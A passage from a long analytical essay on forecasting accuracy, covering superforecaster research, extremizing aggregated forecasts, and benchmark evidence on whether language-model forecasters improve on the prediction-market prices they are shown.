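Training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%. This is typical of the whole tournament: *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports gains of 6% to 11% over four years. Working in a team helped more, especially toward the end of a question, when members had news articles and arguments to share. Untrained teams scored 17% better than untrained individuals in the first week and 38% better in the last.

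The superforecasters' lead is much larger, but it is harder to interpret because they were not randomly assigned. They were talented, had talented teammates, and worked very hard, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. Effort alone probably doesn't explain the lead, because they were already far ahead in the first week. Luck probably doesn't either. Lucky forecasters should fall back toward the average the following year, but Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that the superforecasters did not do so in either of two years.

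One group in the first season worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, which is close to starting from a crowd forecast. They did better than people who worked alone without that information, but worse than teams. Among those with probability training, the scores in the middle weeks were 0.36 without the crowd's forecasts, 0.34 with them and 0.30 in teams. Seeing the crowd's forecasts therefore helped individuals, but testing whether they improved on the crowd would require scoring each person against the crowd forecast they saw.

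### Small, frequent updates

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their forecasts on 481 questions. They measured each person's updating habits on half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that lucky streaks on a few questions could not produce the result. The average forecaster made an initial forecast and one update per question, changing their estimate by 20 percentage points per update. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points per update.

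Forecasters who changed their forecasts in small steps were more accurate, and so were those who changed them often. In a statistical model that accounts for both habits, a typical untrained forecaster scores 0.36, where lower is better. The score is 0.33 for someone whose changes average 10 points and 0.39 for someone whose changes average 31 points. The effect of frequency is about the same size, with a score of 0.33 for 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for 1.1. Re-entering the same forecast also takes effort, but it was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

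Small updates were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, since people who start close to the right answer have little to correct. Frequent updating was unrelated to the accuracy of the first forecast but was the best predictor of the accuracy of the last one.

Telling forecasters to make smaller changes would therefore be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been 30% smaller, and the Brier scores got up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by only 0.3%. Another test suggested that most people's forecasts bounced around too much, but the recalculation tests more directly whether smaller changes would help. Choosing forecasters who make small changes would help far more, because their scores were about 30% better than those of people who make large ones.

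Training seems to have helped partly by giving forecasters better starting points. Trained forecasters made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts, although nobody had told them to, and these smaller changes statistically account for 29% of the benefit of training. A forecaster who starts with a sound base rate is less likely to overreact to the latest news. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives the example of its own superforecasters, who barely changed their Federal Reserve forecasts when markets swung after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, and were right.

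### Why did small changes do worse in demand planning?

At the British manufacturers, planners' large changes improved forecasts more than their small ones. This seems to conflict with the result from Atanasov and colleagues, but both can be true because Fildes and colleagues compared changes by size, while Atanasov and colleagues compared people by the size of the changes they usually make. A good forecaster who learns that a president has resigned should make a large change, and it will probably improve her accuracy more than ten small ones.

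Another difference is that tournament forecasters revise their own earlier estimates, while planners revise the software's. A small change therefore suggests that a tournament forecaster's earlier estimate was good, but it is little evidence of a planner's skill. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people may also be better at judging how far to trust their own past reasoning than a model's.

Tournament forecasters and planners also seem to change their forecasts for different reasons. Tournament forecasters chose when to return to a question, and on average did so about once every three months, so there was often something new to take into account. Planners often seem to have changed forecasts without any real news. Some small tournament changes are also correct just because time has passed, as with the clash in the China seas, whereas a forecast of next month's sales doesn't need this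 kind of change. But the passage of time can't be the whole explanation, because small changes were also associated with accuracy on questions that were not time-sensitive.

Finally, tournament forecasters saw their scores and rankings throughout the season and were rewarded only for accuracy. Planners often have motives besides accuracy, and many never find out whether a change helped.

Updating more often probably stops improving accuracy at some point. Among superforecasters, who already updated often, the link between frequency and accuracy was notably weaker. Forecasters who revisit a question more often also have more chances to react to something irrelevant.

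### Bias, information and noise

Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who made small, frequent updates had a Brier score of 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones (lower is better). About 85% of the difference came from better discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. The other 15% came from better calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Mellers and colleagues also found that superforecasters owed much of their accuracy to discrimination.

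A forecaster may discriminate poorly because they lack information, or because random variation in their forecasts obscures the information they have. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues studied both causes in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), using a statistical model of the tournament data. In their model, bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in someone's forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is the rest.

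Suppose 30% of a set of events will happen. Someone who knows only that says 30% every time and gets an ordinary Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone with enough information to sort the events into a half with a 10% chance and a half with a 50% chance scores 0.17. If that person adds 10 points to every forecast, the bias raises the score by 0.01. If their forecasts are instead randomly 10 points too high or too low, the noise also raises it by 0.01.

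Satopää and colleagues found that lower noise, or random error, contributed to the gains from training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together. Overrides based on hunches add noise, so superforecasters owe some of their advantage to avoiding them. Averaging many people's forecasts also reduces noise if their random errors are independent, but it leaves any bias they share.

### Extremizing: a statistical override of the crowd

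A formula can improve the average of many people's forecasts by moving it away from 50%, an override called extremizing. The Good Judgment Project's best method gave more weight to some forecasters than others, discounted old forecasts, and then extremized the result.

The usual method works with log odds, which stretch out the probability scale near 0% and 100%:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Average the forecasters' log odds, multiply the result by a number d greater than 1, and convert it back to a probability:

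L = d × (average log odds)

final probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose four people say 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%. Their log odds are 0.41, 0.85, 0.85 and 1.39, which average 0.87, or about 70%. Multiplying that average by d = √3 (about 1.73) gives L = 1.51, or a final forecast of about 82%. By the midpoint rule, moving from 70% to 82% improves the expected Brier score if the true chance is above about 76%.

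The average of a group's forecasts can be too cautious even when the individuals are too confident, so there can be reason to make it bolder. Individuals were too confident in the first fifth of a question's life, when events they called certain happened only about 70% of the time. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that someone who should say 98% has far more room to err downward than upward, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. The median avoids this problem, and arguably so does the average of the log odds.

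The other reason to extremize an average forecast, or move it further from 50%, is that each person holds only part of the evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) illustrates this with a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see a different toss, and both see heads. Each should estimate a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss, so their average is also two-thirds. But their combined evidence is two heads in two tosses, which justifies an estimate of three-quarters. If they had both watched the same toss, two-thirds would be right and extremizing would make the estimate worse.

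### How far should one extremize, and when does it fail?

The right value of d depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* analyzes this with a model in which forecasters share some of their sources. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that a small push toward the extremes is more likely to improve the combined forecast than to worsen it.

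Neyman and Roughgarden chose d to do as well as possible in the worst case when nobody knows how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They assumed only that each extra forecaster adds less than the one before. Their d is about 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.48 for four, and it approaches √3 as the number grows. With d = 1.48, the four forecasts above combine to 78% instead of 82%. For a group of four, their method guarantees 49% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with all the evidence could achieve, compared with 41% for plain averaging.

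Their proof covers estimates of quantities, and in it the average moves away from the base rate, which may be far from 50%. Suppose the base rate is 10% and everyone independently finds a reason to say 30%. Extremizing away from 50% with d = √3 lowers the forecast to 19%, even though every forecaster thought the event was more likely than usual. Extremizing away from the base rate raises the forecast to 54%. But if the forecasters all read the same article, the forecast should stay at 30%.

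*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) applied the idea to log odds and tested it on 899 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Averaging the log odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, gave a standard Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing away from 50% improved this to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36%, the share of these events that happened, improved it to 0.106. Forecasters could not have known the 36% in advance, though Sevilla found that the share had been fairly stable over time. Neyman told him that it is best to estimate the extremizing factor, d, from data.

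Superforecasters' forecasts benefit too. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that the best multiplier for superforecasters on ForecastBench was 1.72, though they could calculate it only after the outcomes were known. They also applied a multiplier of √3 to the average forecast from ten runs of their own language-model system, and its Brier score improved from 0.114 to 0.108. Ten runs of one model probably share much of their evidence, so the argument about scattered evidence is weak here. Alur and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to correcting the model's hedging, such as a forecast of 60% when the true chance is 85%.

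Extremizing adds no evidence, so it makes a forecast worse when the average is on the wrong side of 50%. It is also risky when the crowd is already confident. With d = √3, a forecast of 90% becomes 98%, which is an improvement only if such events happen more than 94% of the time. One of the researchers behind the √3 result, commenting on Sevilla's article, suspected that forecasters who agree closely share more evidence, so their average needs less extremizing.

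### Forecasters who could see a machine's forecast

IARPA later ran a competition to test whether people and statistical models forecast better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that competed from April to November 2019 on 398 questions about subjects such as oil prices, disease and elections. Its 547 forecasters came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts.

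SAGE assigned these people at random to three groups. The first saw news and charts of past data. The second also saw a forecast from a standard statistical model that projects a series from its past values. The third could also change the model's settings and adjust its forecast. The charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 questions. The competition's organizers ran a control group of 538 people on a different website, who saw no charts or model forecasts. The table shows accuracy relative to the average forecast on the same question, in standard deviations, where lower is better.

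| What people saw | Median forecaster | Forecaster at the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No charts or model (control) | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts and news | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts, news and model forecast | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| The same, with adjustable model | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The median forecaster did worse in all three SAGE groups than in the control group, while skilled forecasters who saw the model's forecast did better. Their advantage was largest on questions with charts, where they scored −0.618 against −0.545 for the control group. But the control group used a different website, so the fairest comparison is between the randomly assigned groups. In that comparison, median forecasters who saw the model's forecast also did slightly better than those who didn't, and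 the difference was somewhat larger for skilled forecasters.

The adjustable model had no clear added benefit. Benjamin and colleagues included it because Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people accept a model more readily when they can change it, but participants rarely used the controls.

SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.307 on the doubled scale, 10% better than the 0.340 of the best method using only the control group. It drew on forecasts from both the control group and SAGE's own participants, about twice as many people. Using SAGE's formula to combine these human forecasts produced 97% of the advantage, and adding the models' forecasts produced the rest. The models may also have helped indirectly, by improving the forecasts of people who saw them. On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecast of people with access to it was 6%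 better than that of people without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These comparisons test whether seeing a model's forecast helps people, not whether people improve on it. On the 153 questions where Benjamin and colleagues could compare the two, the models beat the average human forecast, so most participants had good reason to defer to them. But the models were slightly less accurate than the best combination of forecasts from people who had not seen the models' forecasts, partly because faulty data led the models to make a few terrible ones. People and models tended to do well on different questions (the correlation between their scores was only 0.3), which is a reason to combine their forecasts.

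It was much harder to tell in advance when to trust the model. Benjamin and colleagues examined many features of the questions and the data, and found none that clearly separated the questions where models did better from those where people did. Late in the competition, they trained a program to pick out the model forecasts that would beat the human crowd. Given one forecast that would beat the crowd and one that wouldn't, the program ranked them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

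## Do language models improve on a crowd forecast they are shown?

Language models usually don't improve on a crowd forecast they are shown, even though the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. This is possible because many tests show the forecaster the market price, and a system that only repeats that price will score well.

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasters answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals' combined forecast beat that of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

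Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots did not catch up by copying them. However, the results do not prove a tie. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, and the data are consistent with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

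Results on ForecastBench are similar. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

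This comparison is less direct than the one in FutureEval. The superforecasters last took part in July 2024 and answered different questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but this argument is weaker because that lead had nearly disappeared in the spring round, although Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* did not appear until September.

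Most of the leading systems are specialized. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August 2026.

### Some models copied the price

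These rankings compare AI systems with people, not with the forecasts the systems started from. Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round, 250 of them, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. On the benchmark's main leaderboard, the instructions for these questions include a recent market or crowd forecast, so a system's answer can be compared with the forecast it was given.

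In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the most accurate AI model on the market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it was mostly copying the market prices in its instructions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. It repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median change was half a percentage point.

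Changes of half a percentage point hardly improve a forecast, even when they are in the right direction. If the true probability is ten points above the market price and the model moves half a point towards it, the expected improvement in the Brier score is 0.005 × (0.20 − 0.005), or about 0.001.

Models could have used the market better than by copying the price in their instructions. As Bastani and colleagues point out, that price was typically ten days old by the deadline, and a system with web access could have looked up a newer one. Copying also hides progress. The best Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year among models that saw the price, compared with 0.036 among models that did not.

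Other early systems did depart from the market price they were shown, and their forecasts were worse than the price. Alur and colleagues note that the best overall system in ForecastBench's original results was given the price in its prompt and had a Brier score of 0.109 on the market questions, while the price alone scored 0.096.

### Did any of 527 entries beat the market?

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market on the questions each had answered. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate.

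This test compared forecasters with a later market price than the one they were shown. ForecastBench shows the price from when it builds each question set, ten days before forecasts are due, but scores market questions against the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices known, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. An entry that copied the shown price would therefore look about 0.008 worse than the market, which would be a significant loss over enough questions.

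Dominus therefore overstates the result by describing the 442 entries as worse than the price they received. Some may have left that price unchanged or improved it slightly. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 69 beat the shown price, though some may have done so by luck. The other 204 scored no better than the shown price, and 239 of the 273 scored no better than the due-date price.

The later price is still a reasonable standard for systems that can search the web, because they could have looked it up. The Forecasting Research Institute gave Dominus much the same reason for using it. The table shows several forecasts' Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026. Higher scores are better.

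| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The shown price, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to convincingly beating the market price. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than that of the due-date price on the same questions (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Both leads were probably about 0.008 larger against the older price in their instructions.

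Neither result is statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark's designers chose as the human standard in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, which was singled out because it topped the leaderboard, partly on the same questions. Testing the best of many entries as if it were the only one makes it easy to mistake luck for skill. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made the same objection: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

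The superforecasters' result has a different weakness. It rests on 57 questions that they all answered on one day in July 2024, and the 95% confidence interval for their lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035. They also saw the market price and sometimes accepted it, as when one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Scores from different months are not comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. ForecastBench calculates the index as

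index = 100 × (1 − √(C + forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score))

where the two Brier scores cover the questions that the forecaster answered, and C is the market's average score on all resolved market questions. C rose by 37% over those months because newly resolved questions were harder to predict, which lowered everyone's index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly reported in April that the best AI system was at 75.8, well behind the superforecasters. The due-date price was then at about 76.3, so at that point no AI system on the leaderboard had beaten it.

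### The same models with and without the price

ForecastBench isolates the effect of the price better than comparisons between different systems do, because it runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the instructions and once without. Adding the price improved the Brier Index in 29 of 30 such pairs of runs, with a median gain of 15.7 points across all 30.

Without the market price, the models scored 51.5, barely better than always saying 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Those last two scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.102 and 0.085, where lower is better. Seeing the price helped the models a lot, but their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average.

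These models had no search tools and saw no news, so they had little information that the market lacked. They were much like a planner who adjusts a sales forecast without new information. The result does not show how a well-informed agent would do.

Several of the top 30 entries on the leaderboard also stayed close to the market. An anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts, the highest share, and others were that close on 40% to 60%. This does not prove that they copied the market, because about half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would be near the market price.

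A market price close to 0% or 100% is also hard to improve on. Suppose the market is at 98%. If the event is certain to happen, raising the forecast to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0004. If 98% is the correct probability, lowering the forecast to 90% worsens the expected score by 0.0064.

Dominus's results fit this. Relative to the market, the average entry did best on questions with prices near 50%. Its Brier score relative to the market was 0.035 better on those questions than on questions with prices near 0% or 100%, a difference twice as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the 90 entries that did not clearly lose to the market, the difference was only 0.013. The average entry may still have lost to the market on questions near 50%, but by less than on the others.

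In a second calculation by Dominus, the average forecaster's error was larger on questions where the market's error was larger, but by only about two-thirds as much. This result is harder to interpret because some of it happens automatically. Anyone who hedges toward 50% has a smaller error than the market when the market is badly wrong. Sorting questions by their price avoids this problem, since the price is known before the outcome.

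### An agent that beat one set of prices and lost to another

The AIA Forecaster is the best-documented case of an agent that improved on a market price it was shown. Alur and colleagues, who built it at the investment firm Bridgewater, tested it on 76 ForecastBench market questions, with and without the price and with and without news search. They blocked it from the main prediction-market sites so that it saw the price only when they supplied it. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, and the value added to the price.

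| Forecast | Brier score | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Model with neither search nor price | 0.116 | −0.020 |
| Model with the price but no search | 0.103 | −0.007 |
| Price alone | 0.096 | 0 |
| Agent with search but no price | 0.085 | +0.011 |
| Agent with search and price | 0.075 | +0.021 |

Without search, the model's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the price it was shown, as were those of ForecastBench's own models. With search, the model's forecasts were considerably more accurate than the price. In a separate comparison on the full set of ForecastBench questions, the agent did better when it chose its own queries and followed up on what it found than when it had to write three queries in advance. With the weaker of two search services, writing the queries in advance was hardly better than not searching.

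The agent did less well on 322 heavily traded markets about politics, economics and technology. Alur and colleagues asked about each market on five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. They also ran a small test on markets that were still open, without giving the agent the price. The last column below shows a weighted average of the agent's forecast and the price, with weights fitted to past results and tested on questions left out of the fitting.

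| Test | Questions | Price | Agent | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Heavily traded markets, past events | 1,610 | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Heavily traded markets, live | 64 | 0.111 | 0.100 | not reported |

Several differences between the tests could explain why the agent beat the price in the first but not in the second.

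The results may differ partly because the prices differed in quality. The second test excluded markets that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. ForecastBench includes questions from Metaculus, where forecasters do not trade, and from Manifold, which uses play money. Prices backed by more trading should contain fewer mistakes for an agent to correct, just as Organon's better statistical model left its managers less to fix. But price quality cannot fully explain the difference, because the live test also used heavily traded markets and the agent was slightly ahead there.

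The age of the price also matters. On the ForecastBench questions, the agent could read roughly ten days of news that the shown price did not reflect. Across the larger set of questions Dominus examined, a ten-day delay worsened the market's Brier score by 0.008. If that is typical, it accounts for more than a third of the agent's lead of 0.021. That part of the improvement is real, but checking the current price would have given the same gain.

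Another problem is that searching for news about past events may reveal what happened. In one case, Alur and colleagues asked for information about a company's shares as of July 2024, and the search service returned a price from July 2025. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing every suspicious forecast changed the agent's score on the full set of ForecastBench questions only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so its overall accuracy probably did not come from leaks.

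Leaks can still make a system look better than the market. When Alur and colleagues put another OpenAI model, OSS-120b, into the same agent, it scored 0.108 on the heavily traded markets, which would have beaten the market price. But 17% of its searches returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. Leaks would have helped the standard agent, so they cannot explain why it lost to the market in this test.

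The samples are also small. Over 76 questions, an average lead of 0.021 adds up to only 1.6 in squared error. If the market gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that question alone adds 0.81 to the market's total. Two or three such surprises that the agent predicted, whether through skill, luck or leaked information, could account for the entire lead. On the same questions, the superforecasters beat the market price by slightly more than the agent did, and even their lead was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.07).

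The agent's loss on the heavily traded markets is uncertain for the same reason. Alur and colleagues report a p-value of 0.057, but five questions about one market are not independent, so this overstates the evidence. The live test had 64 questions, too few to tell whether the agent or the market was more accurate.

### What weight did the agent deserve?

The weighted averages are more informative than whether the agent or the market was more accurate. On the heavily traded markets, the best weight on the agent was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47), and the weighted average beat the market by 0.005.

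The whole interval is below 0.5, the weight needed to justify replacing the price with the agent's forecast. If the true weight is 0.33, a simple average of the two would have scored about 0.107, nearly as good as the best mix. If the true weight is 0.12, the simple average would have done worse than the price alone.

These figures also imply that the agent and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so the agent was not copying the market. Its disagreements with the market contained useful information, but they were on average about three times too large.

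On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best average of the agent's forecast and the price put a weight of 0.87 on the agent, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00. On questions left out of the fitting, the fitted average scored 0.079, worse than the agent's 0.075, partly because 76 questions are too few to estimate a weight well. The agent had already taken the price into account, and its forecasts were worse without it, so the small weight on the price does not mean the price was useless.

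These weights apply to the agent's forecasts after extremizing, and a model without that correction might deserve less.

### Prices and news together

Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on the prediction market Kalshi, gives every model the same news summary and the latest market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025. About three-quarters were sports events.

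Of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market (0.184 against 0.187), and the difference was smaller than the margin of error of 0.006. The other four scored between 0.189 and 0.219. These models are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

All five models were somewhat better calibrated than the market, but most were not more accurate, and none would have made money betting. Yang and colleagues calculated the return from betting a dollar on each market, taking whichever side was the better value according to the model's forecast. GPT-5's bets had the highest return of the five, at 94 cents on the dollar.

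Yang and colleagues tested models on 100 of the events with prices, news, both or neither. Models did best with both and worst with neither. Adding news to prices improved the average only slightly, but it made the results more consistent. News seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and it sometimes made forecasts worse.

This differs from the AIA Forecaster's results, in which search improved the score from 0.103 to 0.075 even when the model had the price. The test designs may explain the difference. Prophet Arena's models received a fixed set of articles that another model had chosen, whereas the AIA Forecaster could search until it found what it needed. Prophet Arena's prices were also current, so they were more likely to reflect recent news already.

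Models given both news and market prices mostly stayed close to the market but were more cautious. When the market treated an outcome as nearly certain, Llama 4 Scout rarely gave as high a probability. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above it when the price was between 50% and 60%. Yang and colleagues plotted only outcomes that happened, for which any forecast below the price counts as a mistake. The pattern is consistent with hedging, but a fair test of whether the caution hurt accuracy would also have to include outcomes that did not happen.

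The averages also combine forecasts made at very different times. Several models did better than the market long before an event but worse in the final hours.

### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared how accurately an AI system, the market and superforecasters had forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI was about as accurate as the market, so it had made the market's forecast neither more nor less accurate. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

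The system's explanations suggest why the two were so close. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which calculates probabilities from futures prices, as its starting points. These explanations may not fully describe how it reached its numbers.

Good Judgment contrasts this with its own superforecasters, who gave a rate cut a 100% chance before the Fed's September 2025 meeting. The market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, so the AI had moved away from the market in the wrong direction rather than simply copying it.

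A single correct call at 100% is weak evidence of skill, however. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%. The longer record is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes a Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. But the Fed normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so two years of forecasts cover only about 16 outcomes.

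Good Judgment argues that an AI tied to market trackers can never resist a market overreaction, because it will move whenever the market does. That would be true of a system that always copied the price, but the test covered only one system, and another could give the market less weight. Good Judgment also has a commercial reason to prefer this reading, and its page about the Financial Times analysis ends with the slogan "Stop guessing. Start Superforecasting." The comparisons come from the newspaper, so they are more credible than the company's interpretation of them.

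## On which questions does a language model beat the market?

Language models have the best chance of beating a prediction market soon after it opens or when its price is near 50%. They do worst just before the market closes or when its price is near 0% or 100%. The most detailed evidence comes from *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), which tested ten models on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet real money.

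Each model forecast each market at five points between its opening and its close, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The instructions did not include the market price. Lee and colleagues used the Brier skill score with the current price as the reference, so a score above zero means the model beat the market.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate model overall. With search, it scored +0.167 just after opening but −0.829 just before close. Four of the ten models beat the market just after opening. Only Opus 4.5 still did so a quarter of the way through, and none did after that. The results also depended heavily on the price:

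| Market price | Forecasts per model | Opus 4.5's skill score | Models that beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 129 | +0.301 | 7 of 10 |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 100 | +0.074 | 2 of 10 |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 267 | −0.188 | 0 of 10 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | −0.692 | 0 of 10 |

### How the skill score exaggerates small errors

A skill score divides the difference between the model's and the market's Brier scores by the market's score, which is tiny when the market is almost certain and right. Suppose the market's prices are correct and a model is always 10 percentage points off. The model's expected Brier score is then 0.01 worse than the market's at every price, but its skill score is much worse when the price is near 0% or 100% than when it is near 50%.

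| Market price | Market's expected Brier score | Skill score of a model 10 points off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.04 |
| 80% | 0.160 | −0.06 |
| 95% | 0.048 | −0.21 |
| 98% | 0.020 | −0.51 |

The scores of −0.692 and +0.301 are therefore not directly comparable. Readers can estimate rough Brier scores from the published figures. A model's overall skill score is an average of its scores in the four price groups, weighted by each group's share of the market's total error. Ten models' scores are enough to solve for those shares. A market priced near 50% has an average Brier score of about 0.25 almost regardless of the outcomes, and this known value makes it possible to convert the shares into Brier scores.

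By this estimate, Opus 4.5's Brier score was about 0.045 worse than the market's on near-certain markets and about 0.075 better on near-even ones. The gain per forecast was larger than the loss, although the skill scores make the loss look more than twice as large as the gain. But about twice as many forecasts were on near-certain markets as on near-even ones, so the total loss slightly exceeded the total gain.

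A forecaster needs little evidence to beat a price near 50%. One who can sort such markets into two groups, with chances of 70% and 30%, gets a Brier score of 0.21, which is a skill score of +0.16. If the groups' chances are 77% and 23%, the skill score is +0.29, about what Opus 4.5 achieved.

The choice of score doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Dividing by the market's error changes the size of a skill score but not its sign, so Opus 4.5 did beat the market on near-even questions and lose to it on near-certain ones. Dominus found a similar pattern on ForecastBench using plain differences in Brier scores.

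### Do early prices contain less information?

Lee and colleagues suggest that models do better early because few people have traded yet, so the price leaves out some public information. The first forecast came 1% of the way through a market's life, less than a day after opening for the typical 89-day market. Half of the markets drew about $35,000 or less in total trading.

The same method gives estimated Brier scores for each stage, and these support the explanation.

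| Stage of the market | Opus 4.5's skill score | Market's Brier score (estimated) | Opus 4.5's Brier score (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| One quarter through | +0.059 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Halfway | −0.136 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Three quarters through | −0.165 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Just before close | −0.829 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Opus 4.5's error fell by about a third as the close approached, but its skill score also fell because the market's error dropped by about 70%.

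A very crude forecast would have beaten the opening price. Only 27% of the 150 markets resolved "yes", and someone who forecast 27% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.20, the same as Opus 4.5. Nobody could have known the exact figure in advance, but a forecaster who only expected most such markets to resolve "no" could have come close to that score. Opus 4.5's lead at opening is therefore weak evidence that it had information about individual markets. Its result on near-even markets is better evidence, because a constant forecast could have matched it only if fewer than about 23% of those markets resolved "yes".

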